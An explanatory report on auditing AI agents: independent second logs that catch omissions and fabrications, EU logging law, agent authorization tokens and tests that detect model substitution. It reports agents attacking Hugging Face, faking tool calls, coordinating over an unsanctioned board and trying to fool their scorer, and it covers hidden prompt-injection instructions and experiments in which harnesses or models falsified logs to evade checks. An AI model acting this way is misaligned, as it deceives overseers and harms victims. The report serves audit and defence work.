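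Dai and colleagues built a second log for coding agents from two recorders, which took about 230 lines of code. One sits between the harness and the model and copies every request and reply. The other logs every process that starts on the agent's machine and every file that changes. The harness can't easily bypass these recorders because it has to call the model and act on the machine to do its work. A program then compares the second log with the harness's own log. Events that appear only in the second log are omissions, and events that appear only in the harness's log are fabrications or rewrites.

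In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before any of the GPT-5.5 runs. The program then reported 64 of 66 alterations, including 29 of 30 omissions, and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. It correctly reported omissions in 15 of those clean records, where SWE-agent's tool calls were missing. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, the researchers also compared 199 clean records from two sets of runs with the ledger of a different task, and the program flagged all of them.

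An earlier test, on the DeepSeek runs, shows how much preparation the rules need. The program reported 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions that the researchers had listed in advance, it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the output of a run's final tool call never goes back to the model, so the recorder between harness and model never receives it. After the researchers read the records and added more exceptions, the number of false alarms fell to one. A firm with its own log format should probably expect many false alarms at first.

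All of this took place in short coding tasks under a single operator. In the main tests, a script made a single change to each altered record after it was finished. A firm in a real dispute could work harder to make a false story consistent.

### How a second writer can fail

A harness could try to avoid the recorders by reaching the model or the internet some other way. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers put each harness in an isolated network whose only exit was the recorder, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. However, these were ordinary harnesses that had not been instructed to break out.

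A recorder may also record messages without recording their effects. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues modified a harness so that whenever the key test failed, it changed the output to a pass before the output reached the model or the record. The recorder next to the model copied the false result the harness sent. The recorder on the machine logged the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. This revealed the false result in all 11 runs where the test failed, with no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering. An exit code shows that a test failed but not what it printed, so it would miss subtler changes to the output.

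The same thing could happen with the email agent. If the model asks for an email to the client's lawyer and the harness changes the recipient to a newspaper, a recording of the model's messages will show the lawyer's address, while the mail gateway's log will show the newspaper's. The gateway has no record of the model's request, so an auditor needs both records to tell whether the model or the harness chose the newspaper.

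Someone who knows the comparison rules can also look for gaps in them. The researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules and the ledger and asked it to slip one fabrication into each of 100 records, over two rounds. All 65 of its attempts with newly written text failed. The other 35 reused a genuine sentence from the record, and all of them passed, because the rules checked only whether the sentence had ever appeared in the ledger. A stricter version, which let each genuine sentence account for only one entry, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness that the original rules had passed.

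Collusion is harder to deal with. If the firm runs both the agent and the recorders, it can change both accounts so that they agree. Zhao's proofs assume that this doesn't happen. One answer is to find a copy that the firm doesn't hold. Dai and colleagues asked the model provider for its stored copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. When they later tried two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. A provider's copy also doesn't record what happened on the firm's own machine, including the exit codes.

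This doesn't help if the provider itself is under suspicion. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI both made the models and ran the agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three outside investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, and Redwood Research reports that the company shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. This access was unusually generous, but the evidence still came from the company being audited. In a case like this, the victim is the natural second writer, because its servers also record the attack.

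### What it costs to record every action

The delay is small. Passing a model call through the recorder in *Hearsay* took about 1.2 milliseconds at the median. Nian and colleagues measured 8.3 milliseconds per action for their system, which would still add only about eight seconds over a thousand actions.

Storage is also manageable, since the ledger needs to hold only 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. The researchers' version held 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the recorder kept every rewrite.

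The larger burdens come from setting up and running the system. Each log format in *Hearsay* needed its own rule of 15 to 26 lines, plus exceptions, and somebody has to update these when the harness changes. If every action must pass through one gateway, a broken gateway stops the agent unless the firm lets actions through unrecorded, which leaves the log incomplete again. The log also creates a second copy of any confidential material the agent handled. Zhao suggests keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs.

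None of this requires new science. For email, payments and other actions that already pass through someone else's system, adding a second writer mostly requires adoption. For an agent that can run arbitrary programs, it also takes engineering that Dai and colleagues have shown to be feasible in a sandbox.

### Channels that nobody records

Nobody has a general method for showing that an agent has no unrecorded way to act. Zhao lists this among the things that can't be shown even when every record is present. The coverage theorem explains why more records of the same kind, such as more entries in the gateway's log, can't show that the gateway was the only way out. A claim can have support only if the independent records would have shown any violation, and that depends on how the firm built its systems.

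Engineers can close the routes they know about, as Dai and colleagues did with their isolated network. An office agent is likely to have many more routes, which may include a web browser, a calendar that emails invitations through another company's servers, and a cloud account that can start new machines. Even an approved route can carry something unexpected. An agent could put a sentence from a confidential document into the address of a web page it requests, and the gateway would log the request as an ordinary page visit.

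Agents may also find communication channels that nobody planned. Redwood Research reports that about 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident sent over 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. The investigators could not have counted messages sent through a channel that left no traces.

Even if the firm's engineers have closed every route, the client's lawyer has only their word for it. The lawyer could send an expert to inspect the network, but an inspection in April is weak evidence of how the network was set up in March, and the firm might run a second copy of the agent on a machine it never mentions.

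The lawyer can narrow the claim to "Every email with an attachment that the agent sent through this gateway in March had a valid permission." The gateway's log and the permission log can support that claim if both are complete, the gateway records which program sent each email, and the people who keep the logs are honest. To drop "through this gateway" from the claim, the auditor has to assume that the agent had no other way to send email, and should write that assumption next to the verdict.

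## What should an AI audit log contain, and who may read it?

Even a log with no missing entries is of little use to an investigator if each entry contains too little. Suppose the firm's agent recorded the email of 6 March like this:

```
2026-03-06 10:14   send_email   attachment=41ab...07   status=ok
```

The client's lawyer learns from the log entry that the agent tried to send a certain file, and when. The entry lacks the fields needed to answer most of the lawyer's other questions.

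| Missing field | What the lawyer can't find out |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Whether the firm used the model its auditor had tested |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | Whether the firm had told the agent to ask before sending |
| Tool definitions (the descriptions of its tools that the model reads) | Whether the model had reason to think that send_email only saves a draft |
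| Inputs | Whether a document the agent read told it to email the press |
| Full arguments of the action | Who the recipient was |
| Result | Whether the mail server accepted the email or returned an error |
| Approval | Who agreed to the email, and whether they saw the recipient |
| Configuration changes | Whether someone had switched off the approval step that morning |

Running the agent again can't reliably fill these gaps, because the same model may respond differently the second time.

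*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The customer complains months later, when the bank may already have changed the model, the prompts and the settings. Records of those changes are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The paper proposes treating prompts, tool definitions and safety policies as versioned items, so that every change has a recorded author and date. A log entry then needs only a version number or hash for each item, provided the bank keeps the items themselves.

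In another hypothetical case, a clinic's AI assistant drafts visit notes, and some patients with abnormal test results get their follow-up late. The investigators need to know how often doctors accepted a draft almost unchanged, so the log has to record what people did with the output as well as what the model wrote.

The "ok" in the firm's entry is also ambiguous. It could mean that the policy allowed the email, that the harness passed the request on, that the mail tool ran, or that the email arrived. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes a separate signed record for each stage. One record holds a hash of the action that was authorised, and another holds a hash of the action that the program carried out. If the harness changed the recipient after the approval, the hashes would differ. The record of the effect also states whether the observer was the program that acted.

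Abak's protocol is experimental, and a signed report can still be false. The format also doesn't require a copy of the policy in force when a decision was made, so a later reader may be unable to tell whether the decision complied with it.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires logging throughout a high-risk system's lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major modifications, support monitoring after the system's release, and help the businesses that use the system monitor it. For most systems, the article lists these purposes but no specific fields. But logs for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result.

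Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise. A firm that keeps its logs for only six months could delete the entry for 6 March in early September, before a client complains in October and asks for it.

The firm in the email case may not have even this duty, because summarizing documents and emailing them probably isn't a high-risk use. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives credit scoring, CV screening, insurance pricing and the triage of emergency calls as examples of high-risk uses.

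The article gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties, which was correct when it appeared in April. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has since moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including the four above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Two technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail, but both were still drafts in April 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, was a Draft International Standard, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging and human oversight.

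Article 12 requires record-keeping but doesn't mention tamper-evidence, so a firm might comply with an ordinary text file that its own staff can rewrite. Investigators routinely use unsigned logs, but they need some other reason to believe them, such as a match with somebody else's records. The Help Net Security article, written by someone building a tool for signing agent logs, therefore goes too far in arguing that such a file has no value as evidence.

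### The records of the Hugging Face attack

The investigations of the July 2026 attack relied heavily on such matches. Hugging Face had its own platform logs and recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. To reconstruct the actions, the company decoded most of the encrypted material in the agents' logs, worked out which commands the agents had run, and matched these with entries in its platform logs.

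When Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, the company had more than 17,000 recorded events but still didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI had that information but didn't realise it was relevant. According to OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July while investigating a separate alert. The credentials were among files that OpenAI's agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. It had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

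OpenAI could have found out sooner, because a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious network activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation that were using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The logging worked in this case, and the failure was in how people responded to it.

For its outside investigation, METR's team received about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of which were fragments of files. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated those times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

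To estimate how much was missing from the transcripts, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' working environments reset. This is another second-writer comparison, although both records came from OpenAI. The board may also have been incomplete, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. METR saw no successful deletions but couldn't rule them out.

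METR's and OpenAI's accounts of tampering are hard to reconcile. METR found faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and all of them looked like small tests. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both may be right if OpenAI means that no agent altered a log after it was written, and if the logger accurately recorded results that were already false.

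Some figures in the press are wrong or easy to misread. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports "thousands" of agents on the message board, but METR counted about 1,200, of which about 700 joined the attack. Axios may have confused this figure with the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in total. The 70,000 messages that Axios mentions include about 6,000 files. Kuan, the developer of halo-record, told Help Net Security that the intrusion took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. Hugging Face recovered that many actions, so the true total may be higher. The recovered actions span about four and a half days and include preparation elsewhere, whereas OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July.

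### Protecting people without destroying the evidence

A log with enough detail to answer all the lawyer's questions would also contain the client's papers, the recipients' addresses and whatever Alvarez typed. EU data protection law lets people ask a firm to delete their personal data, with exceptions for data the firm needs for a legal duty or claim. But deleting an entry breaks the hash chain, so designers look for ways to remove the content while keeping the chain intact.

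An audit log can omit the content itself. According to Help Net Security, halo-record keeps only a hash of each value and a summary, which it redacts by looking for common formats of passwords and personal data. This should catch a card number but will probably miss a sentence about somebody's illness. Nobody can search the hashes by topic or recover a lost attachment from them.

Hashing also fails to hide short or predictable values, such as "yes" or "no", because someone can hash every possibility and look for a match. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates. A nine-digit identity number has a billion possible values, which would take under two minutes to try at ten million hashes per second. Adding a secret random number before hashing, as in a commitment, prevents this but makes records harder to compare. If each system added its own number, the permission and the gateway's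 entry would contain different hashes of the same attachment.

Another option is to encrypt the content and build the hash chain over the encrypted version. The firm can then erase an entry by destroying the key that decrypts it. The chain can still be verified because the encrypted data haven't changed. Each person or entry needs a separate key, or erasing one person's data would erase everyone's.

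*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks agents' tool calls and encrypts the stored content under a master key. When someone requests erasure, the gateway clears the encrypted content but leaves the row in place, so the chain stays whole. Anyone with the master key and an old backup could presumably still read the erased content.

Erasing an entry's content removes evidence for everyone, including an employee who needs it to clear their name. A firm can't prove that it destroyed every copy of a key, and it might use a privacy request as an excuse to erase an embarrassing entry. It would help to log each erasure and who approved it, and to suspend erasures once a dispute has begun.

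The firm can also keep every entry and disclose only some. A Merkle tree allows this, but the proof for entry 3 in the earlier example includes the hash of entry 4. If entry 4 is something like "approval: no", the lawyer can guess it and check the guess against the hash. Each entry therefore needs its own secret random number too.

Selective disclosure also allows cherry-picking. The lawyer can reduce this risk by choosing the entries at random, which works well for finding frequent violations. If 5% of entries break the policy, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the only violation in a log of 10,000 entries is the email that started the dispute, the chance of finding it falls to 0.6%.

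Outside investigators can sometimes read full logs that the public sees only in part. METR's investigators worked with unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI, to protect its intellectual property, let them quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public report, so they had to paraphrase others. By contrast, Hugging Face quoted the attackers' commands verbatim from its own evidence, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

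### Searching a log that is too long to read

Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face case ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so nobody could read them all. The investigators had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and spent about \$400,000 worth of computing credits in six days. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check properly.

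Some of that analysis was wrong. METR reports that one agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless description. The summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second model reviewing the episode suggested that the first model may have overstated the concern. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators couldn't rule out that it was covering for them.

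The commercial models Hugging Face tried first blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of days.

An ordinary program can answer a precise question, such as which emails have no matching permission, and anyone can rerun it. When a question needs judgement, the answer can depend on the definition used. When METR used a classifier to find agents interested in tampering with their transcripts, a strict definition gave at least 20%, while looser ones gave around 50%.

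An auditor can make the summariser cite the log entries behind each finding and then read a sample of those entries. This exposes invented findings but not missed ones. To estimate how much the summariser misses, the auditor could plant known events in a copy of the log and count how many the summariser reports, although events an agent has tried to hide may be harder to spot than planted ones. No known method guarantees that a summary of free text includes everything important.

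### Whether written reasoning shows why an agent acted

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called a chain of thought, can change an investigator's view of the motive. Hugging Face, working from the agents' actions, believed that they had broken in to steal the solutions to their test. METR had the written reasoning and reached a different conclusion that also fits the break-in: many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and they seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

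There are some reasons to take this text seriously. The agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, and although they worked hard to falsify their recorded actions, they did little to disguise their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" OpenAI also tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, which should make them less likely to make the text look innocent.

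An agent's written reason for an action does not establish what caused it. The agent may be influenced by something it never mentions, and it might write differently if it expected an investigator to read its reasoning. The reasoning is probably better evidence of what the agent had noticed than of why it acted. For example, if an agent writes that a server is outside its task and then attacks it, it is hard to argue that the agent hadn't noticed the limit.

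A better test of motive would be to change the supposed reason and rerun the model. If agents tamper with transcripts to fool a scorer, they should do so less often when told that the scorer doesn't read them. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. In the Hugging Face case, investigators couldn't do this for the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

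In the email case, the agent might have written, "The user asked me to send this to the press." The lawyer can look for that request in the recorded inputs. If it isn't there, the agent may have misread something or made the request up, and the lawyer can't tell which from the agent's explanation alone.

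## How can it be established who authorised an AI agent's action?

An agent's log may record an approval as a single line such as "user approved". The client's lawyer has to find out which agent acted, which person approved, and exactly what that person allowed. The firm may be able to prove only some of this. For example, a login record can show that Alvarez was using the agent on 6 March without showing that Alvarez agreed to send this attachment to the press.

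The agent and the person are hardest to tell apart when the agent uses the person's login. The mail server then records Alvarez as the sender, whether Alvarez or the agent sent the email. NIST warned against this practice in an August 2026 post, summarized in @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* (2026). NIST wants each agent to have its own identity, linked to the person it acts for.

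### From signing in to an access token

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use it for AI agents. By September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, had adopted this text and replaced it with a draft called "AI Identity Management System". The new draft is still a work in progress, and nobody is required to follow it.

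Suppose Alvarez wants the agent to email a contract to the client's outside lawyer. The process has five steps:

1. The agent sends Alvarez's browser to the authorization server with a request for permission.
2. Alvarez signs in to the server, preferably by a method that resists fake login pages, and approves the request. The agent never sees the password.
3. The server sends the agent a code.
4. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token. The token names the agent, the person, the service it is meant for and the limits of the permission.
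5. The agent presents the token to the mail service. The service checks that the token is genuine and current, and that it covers this email.

The language model must never hold these credentials. Ordinary software around the model presents them, so a hostile document can't make the model reveal them.

A token shows what was authorised only as precisely as its limits specify. If the limit is "send email", the token doesn't show that anyone approved a particular recipient. In Zhao's case, the agent's settings let it email any address, although its task involved only one outside lawyer. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed permissions, which could name the recipient and the attachment.

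*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system, meant to let any service that deals with an agent verify that it is an AI agent, which person it acts for, and what that person has allowed. The system uses an ID token for the person, another for the agent, and a delegation token that refers to both, for example by their hashes. The important difference is that the person signs the delegation token, whereas an OAuth server normally issues the access token itself.

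This would matter if Alvarez and the firm blamed each other. The firm runs its own authorization server, so it could invent a permission Alvarez never gave. It couldn't forge Alvarez's signature without Alvarez's key, but an employer often manages its employees' devices and may be able to access the keys on them.

People find it easiest to set an agent's limits in plain language, such as "don't share anything sensitive", but a model may misread these instructions, or a hostile document may cause it to ignore them. Ordinary software can reliably enforce rules about which folders or websites the agent may use. South and colleagues therefore suggest that a model translate the person's instructions into such rules, which the person then checks. They leave open how accurate the translation would be.

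### When one agent delegates to another

Say the document agent needs a contract translated and passes the job to a translation agent. It could hand over its own token, but then the translation agent could read the client's whole folder. Instead, the authorization server can exchange the token for a narrower one:

| | Document agent's token | Translation agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Acts for | Alvarez | Alvarez |
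| Agent | Document agent | Translation agent |
| Permission | Read every file in the client's folder | Read one contract |
| Valid for | One hour | Five minutes |

Kasselman and colleagues also recommend transaction tokens for requests that pass through several internal services. Each token is tied to the details of one transaction, so a thief who searches a crash report and finds a token for a \$50 payment can't use it to pay out \$5,000.

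If the translation agent belongs to another company, that company probably has its own authorization server. The document agent first requests a signed statement from its home server, then presents it to the other company's server, which issues its own token. This works only if the second server already trusts the first. The exchange also splits the evidence between the two companies, so an investigator may need records from both.

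Even complete records don't settle who is responsible. The tokens can show that Alvarez's permission passed to the document agent and then to the translation agent, but they don't contain the instructions that each agent gave the next. "Summarize this for the client" might become "send this to everyone involved" after three agents have reworded it, even though every token is still valid. The OAuth standard for exchanging tokens allows a token to list earlier agents in the chain, but requires services to ignore them when deciding whether to grant access. Zhao leaves responsibility along such chains to future work.

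People working on these standards disagree about how much is missing. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the IETF draft came about, argues that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." NIST is less confident. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asked the public how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie that action to a person's approval so that nobody can plausibly deny it later.

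They received more than 600 responses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), NIST responded in October with ten design principles and acknowledged that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. NIST's project also initially excluded outside agents from untrusted sources, which leaves out the harder problem of what a company should do when a stranger's agent presents a token from a server the company doesn't know.

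### One email with a permission and one without

The firm's policy requires a permission that Zhao calls a grant. A person has to approve it, so a grant that the agent obtains on its own behalf doesn't count. The email of 4 March meets the policy because the grant in the agent's log, g-5531, matches the other two logs, and the token was still valid when the agent sent the email.

The only evidence that anyone approved the 6 March email is the click in the chat window. Under the IETF draft, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and the agent has to tie them to a grant from the authorization server. This rule makes sense because the agent's own software displays the chat window and records the click. A faulty or hijacked agent could show Alvarez one recipient and send the email to another, or record a click that never happened.

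The agent should have turned the click into a request to the server. The server could then have sent a notification to Alvarez's phone and issued a grant only after Alvarez approved the request there. Kasselman and colleagues admit that this part needs more work, because the existing protocol for such notifications is poorly suited to approvals in the middle of a task. The firm could also have prevented the email by having the gateway refuse any attachment without a valid grant.

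Zhao proves that an independent record of the approval is necessary. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient and the attachment. If that approval is missing from the independent records for even one email, no sound rule can return "supported". As with missing log entries, the proof compares two histories that leave the same records. Here, Alvarez approved the email to the press in one history, and nobody did in the other.

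The result also applies to records that are too vague. If the server recorded only that Alvarez allowed "an email to an outside address", the record would not show whether Alvarez meant the press or the client's lawyer. Zhao notes that the minimum audit record in the IETF draft includes the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A firm that records only this minimum could follow the draft and still be unable to show that its emails met the policy.

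The proof assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner, which is false if a colleague used Alvarez's unlocked laptop. The missing grant shows that the 6 March email broke the policy, but it doesn't show that Alvarez opposed sending it. Alvarez may have read the address, wanted the email to go out, and believed that clicking in the chat window was enough.

### Whether the approver understood

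Even with a perfect grant for the 6 March email, the lawyer would not know whether Alvarez had read it. People who see dozens of approval requests a day tend to approve them without reading. NIST compares this to the fatigue people get from login prompts on their phones, and warns that too many requests can weaken accountability.

Approving related actions together can reduce the number of requests. Under the policy in Zhao's case, one grant can list several documents for the same recipient. NIST describes a similar idea, a "flight plan" that a person approves in advance and that limits what the agent may do. Grouping approvals helps only up to a point, because someone who approves a list of two hundred documents probably hasn't thought about each one.

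The firm could save exactly what the approval screen displayed and how long Alvarez took to approve it. If Alvarez approved a forty-page attachment after two seconds, that would be good evidence that Alvarez hadn't read it just then. A ten-minute delay would prove little, because Alvarez might have been away from the screen. No known method can establish from such records that a person understood what they approved.

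### Hostile instructions under a valid permission

Suppose Alvarez has given the agent broad permission to email documents from the folder. One of the documents contains a hidden instruction to send everything to a press address, and the agent obeys. The token is genuine, the agent is the right one, and the permission covers the email, but Alvarez never asked the agent to send it.

Kodathala's gateway deals with part of this problem. Each user signs every message to the agent with a secret key, and every tool call must refer to the latest verified message. If a stranger in a shared chat writes "the owner has approved this", the claim has no effect because the stranger doesn't have the owner's key. Kodathala tested three designs on nine cases from a published study of agent failures. The gateway blocked all nine, a design that checked the details of each action but not the user's identity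 blocked four, and a design that used delegation tokens without such detailed checks blocked none. Kodathala ran the comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing.

The gateway can't distinguish a request from Alvarez from one that came from a document the agent read while working for Alvarez. The only protection against requests from documents is a limit on what Alvarez's agent may do, such as a list of allowed recipients. In a standard set of banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven tool calls that attackers had induced, but it also blocked a legitimate payment to a new recipient. The gateway protects only the tools that are called through it. When Kodathala left two agents' built-in tools switched on, the model used those and bypassed the gateway.

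Official terminology can add to the confusion. US agencies published guidance in October 2026 on incidents in which an agent takes "uninstructed" actions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the guidance treats an action caused by a hostile document as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. This sensibly separates hijacked agents from those that go wrong by themselves, but it means that nobody with authority may have wanted an "instructed" action.

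### What a permanent identity reveals

Auditors want every person and agent to have a stable identifier, so that they can match records from different systems. But the same identifier also lets companies track a person across services. If Alvarez's assistant uses one identity to book a medical appointment and apply for a job, the clinic and the employer could combine their records about Alvarez.

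South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for work and private life. They also discuss verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that let a person disclose only the facts a service needs. The IETF draft recommends tokens that a service can interpret only by querying the authorization server. This keeps personal data out of the token, but the queries can reveal to the server's operator which services Alvarez's agent visits and when.

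A compromise already exists for ordinary logins, where the identity provider can give each service a different identifier for the same person. The services then can't match their records by identifier, but an investigator can with the provider's help. This gives the provider a lot of influence over the evidence, because the investigator has to trust its list of which identifiers belong to whom.

### Whether it is still the same agent

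A stable identifier may also hide changes to the agent. Suppose Alvarez approves a permission on Monday, and on Tuesday the firm installs a new model, rewrites the system prompt and adds a tool for posting on social media. The agent keeps its identifier and its token, but it may behave very differently from the one Alvarez agreed to.

Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one identifier per agent and want it to remain stable, but they don't specify which changes would make it a different agent. Under their draft, the system that issues credentials may check the agent's software and settings each time it renews a credential, but each firm chooses the checks. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware or software.

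The firm could put a hash of the model version, prompt and tool definitions into the agent's ID token. If Alvarez's delegation token contained a hash of that ID token, as in the design by South and colleagues, changing any of the three would break the link and require a new approval. Even correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would break it, so the firm would need a rule for which changes matter. And if the firm rents its model from a provider, it can hash only the provider's name for the model, which may stay the same when the model changes.

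## Can statistical tests show which model produced an answer?

Suppose the firm in the email case rents its model from a provider and wants to rule out the cheaper substitute that Balan and colleagues warn about. The provider could substitute a smaller model, or it could quantize the advertised one, storing its weights with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the memory needed for the weights to a quarter but can make the answers worse. Some providers disclose that they quantize, but the firm needs a way to detect when a provider has quantized the model without saying so or has broken it by accident.

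### Honest faults that look like cheating

Anyone can download Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and sell access to it. Moonshot AI complained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that K2's performance varied between vendors and that customers had no easy way to check. It released a test that sends a vendor a fixed set of prompts and compares the vendor's tool calls with those from Moonshot AI's own service (EvalScope, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference on coarse measures of this kind.

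A vendor can score very badly even with exactly the right weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of the genuine K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. Moonshot AI's service had made 1,286 successful tool calls on the test, but the engineer's copy made only 218. Most of the failures occurred because vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. After Moonshot AI corrected this and another formatting error, the number of successful calls rose to about 1,000. About 300 calls still failed, some because the model tried to use tools that the request didn't offer. Moonshot AI's service has extra software that prevents such calls, and vLLM had no equivalent. Even an honest vendor that runs only the model will therefore differ from the official service.

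Model developers can also degrade their own services without noticing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude models worse in August and September of that year. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes dropped the most likely next token from consideration. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company says that it never reduces quality because of demand, but its customers had no way to confirm that bugs were the cause.

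### Why running the model again gives a different answer

The obvious check is to give the same prompt to a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers. For each new token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token. Code called the sampler then picks one, partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the sampler always picks the token with the highest logit, so the answer should be the same every time.

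In practice, a model's output often isn't reproducible, because computers round after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and so does the next sum, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they also add far more numbers, and they split long sums into blocks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the split depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

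These errors matter only when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. But once an error changes one token, all the later ones may change too, because the model generates each token based on the ones before it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which ran one prompt through the same model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

The lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 runs gave the same answer, but they were slower. One task took 42 seconds instead of 26, according to a forum summary of the lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The kernels also guarantee identical results only while the model, the software and the chip stay the same. A verifier with a different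 chip still has to decide whether a difference is too large to come from rounding.

### Comparing many answers with a reference

One way around this is to ignore individual answers and compare large numbers of them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model. They compare answers in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same token, and then compute

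difference = (average matches within the reference's answers) + (average matches within the provider's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two)

Suppose two answers from the reference match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the provider. If an answer from the reference and one from the provider also match at 12 positions on average, the difference is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If they match at only 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To check whether a difference of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recompute the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference of 6 or more, the test flags the provider.

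With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, this test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models, and it wrongly flagged about 5% of faithful ones. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model. It also detected fine-tuning (further training on new data) more than half the time, even when the new data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

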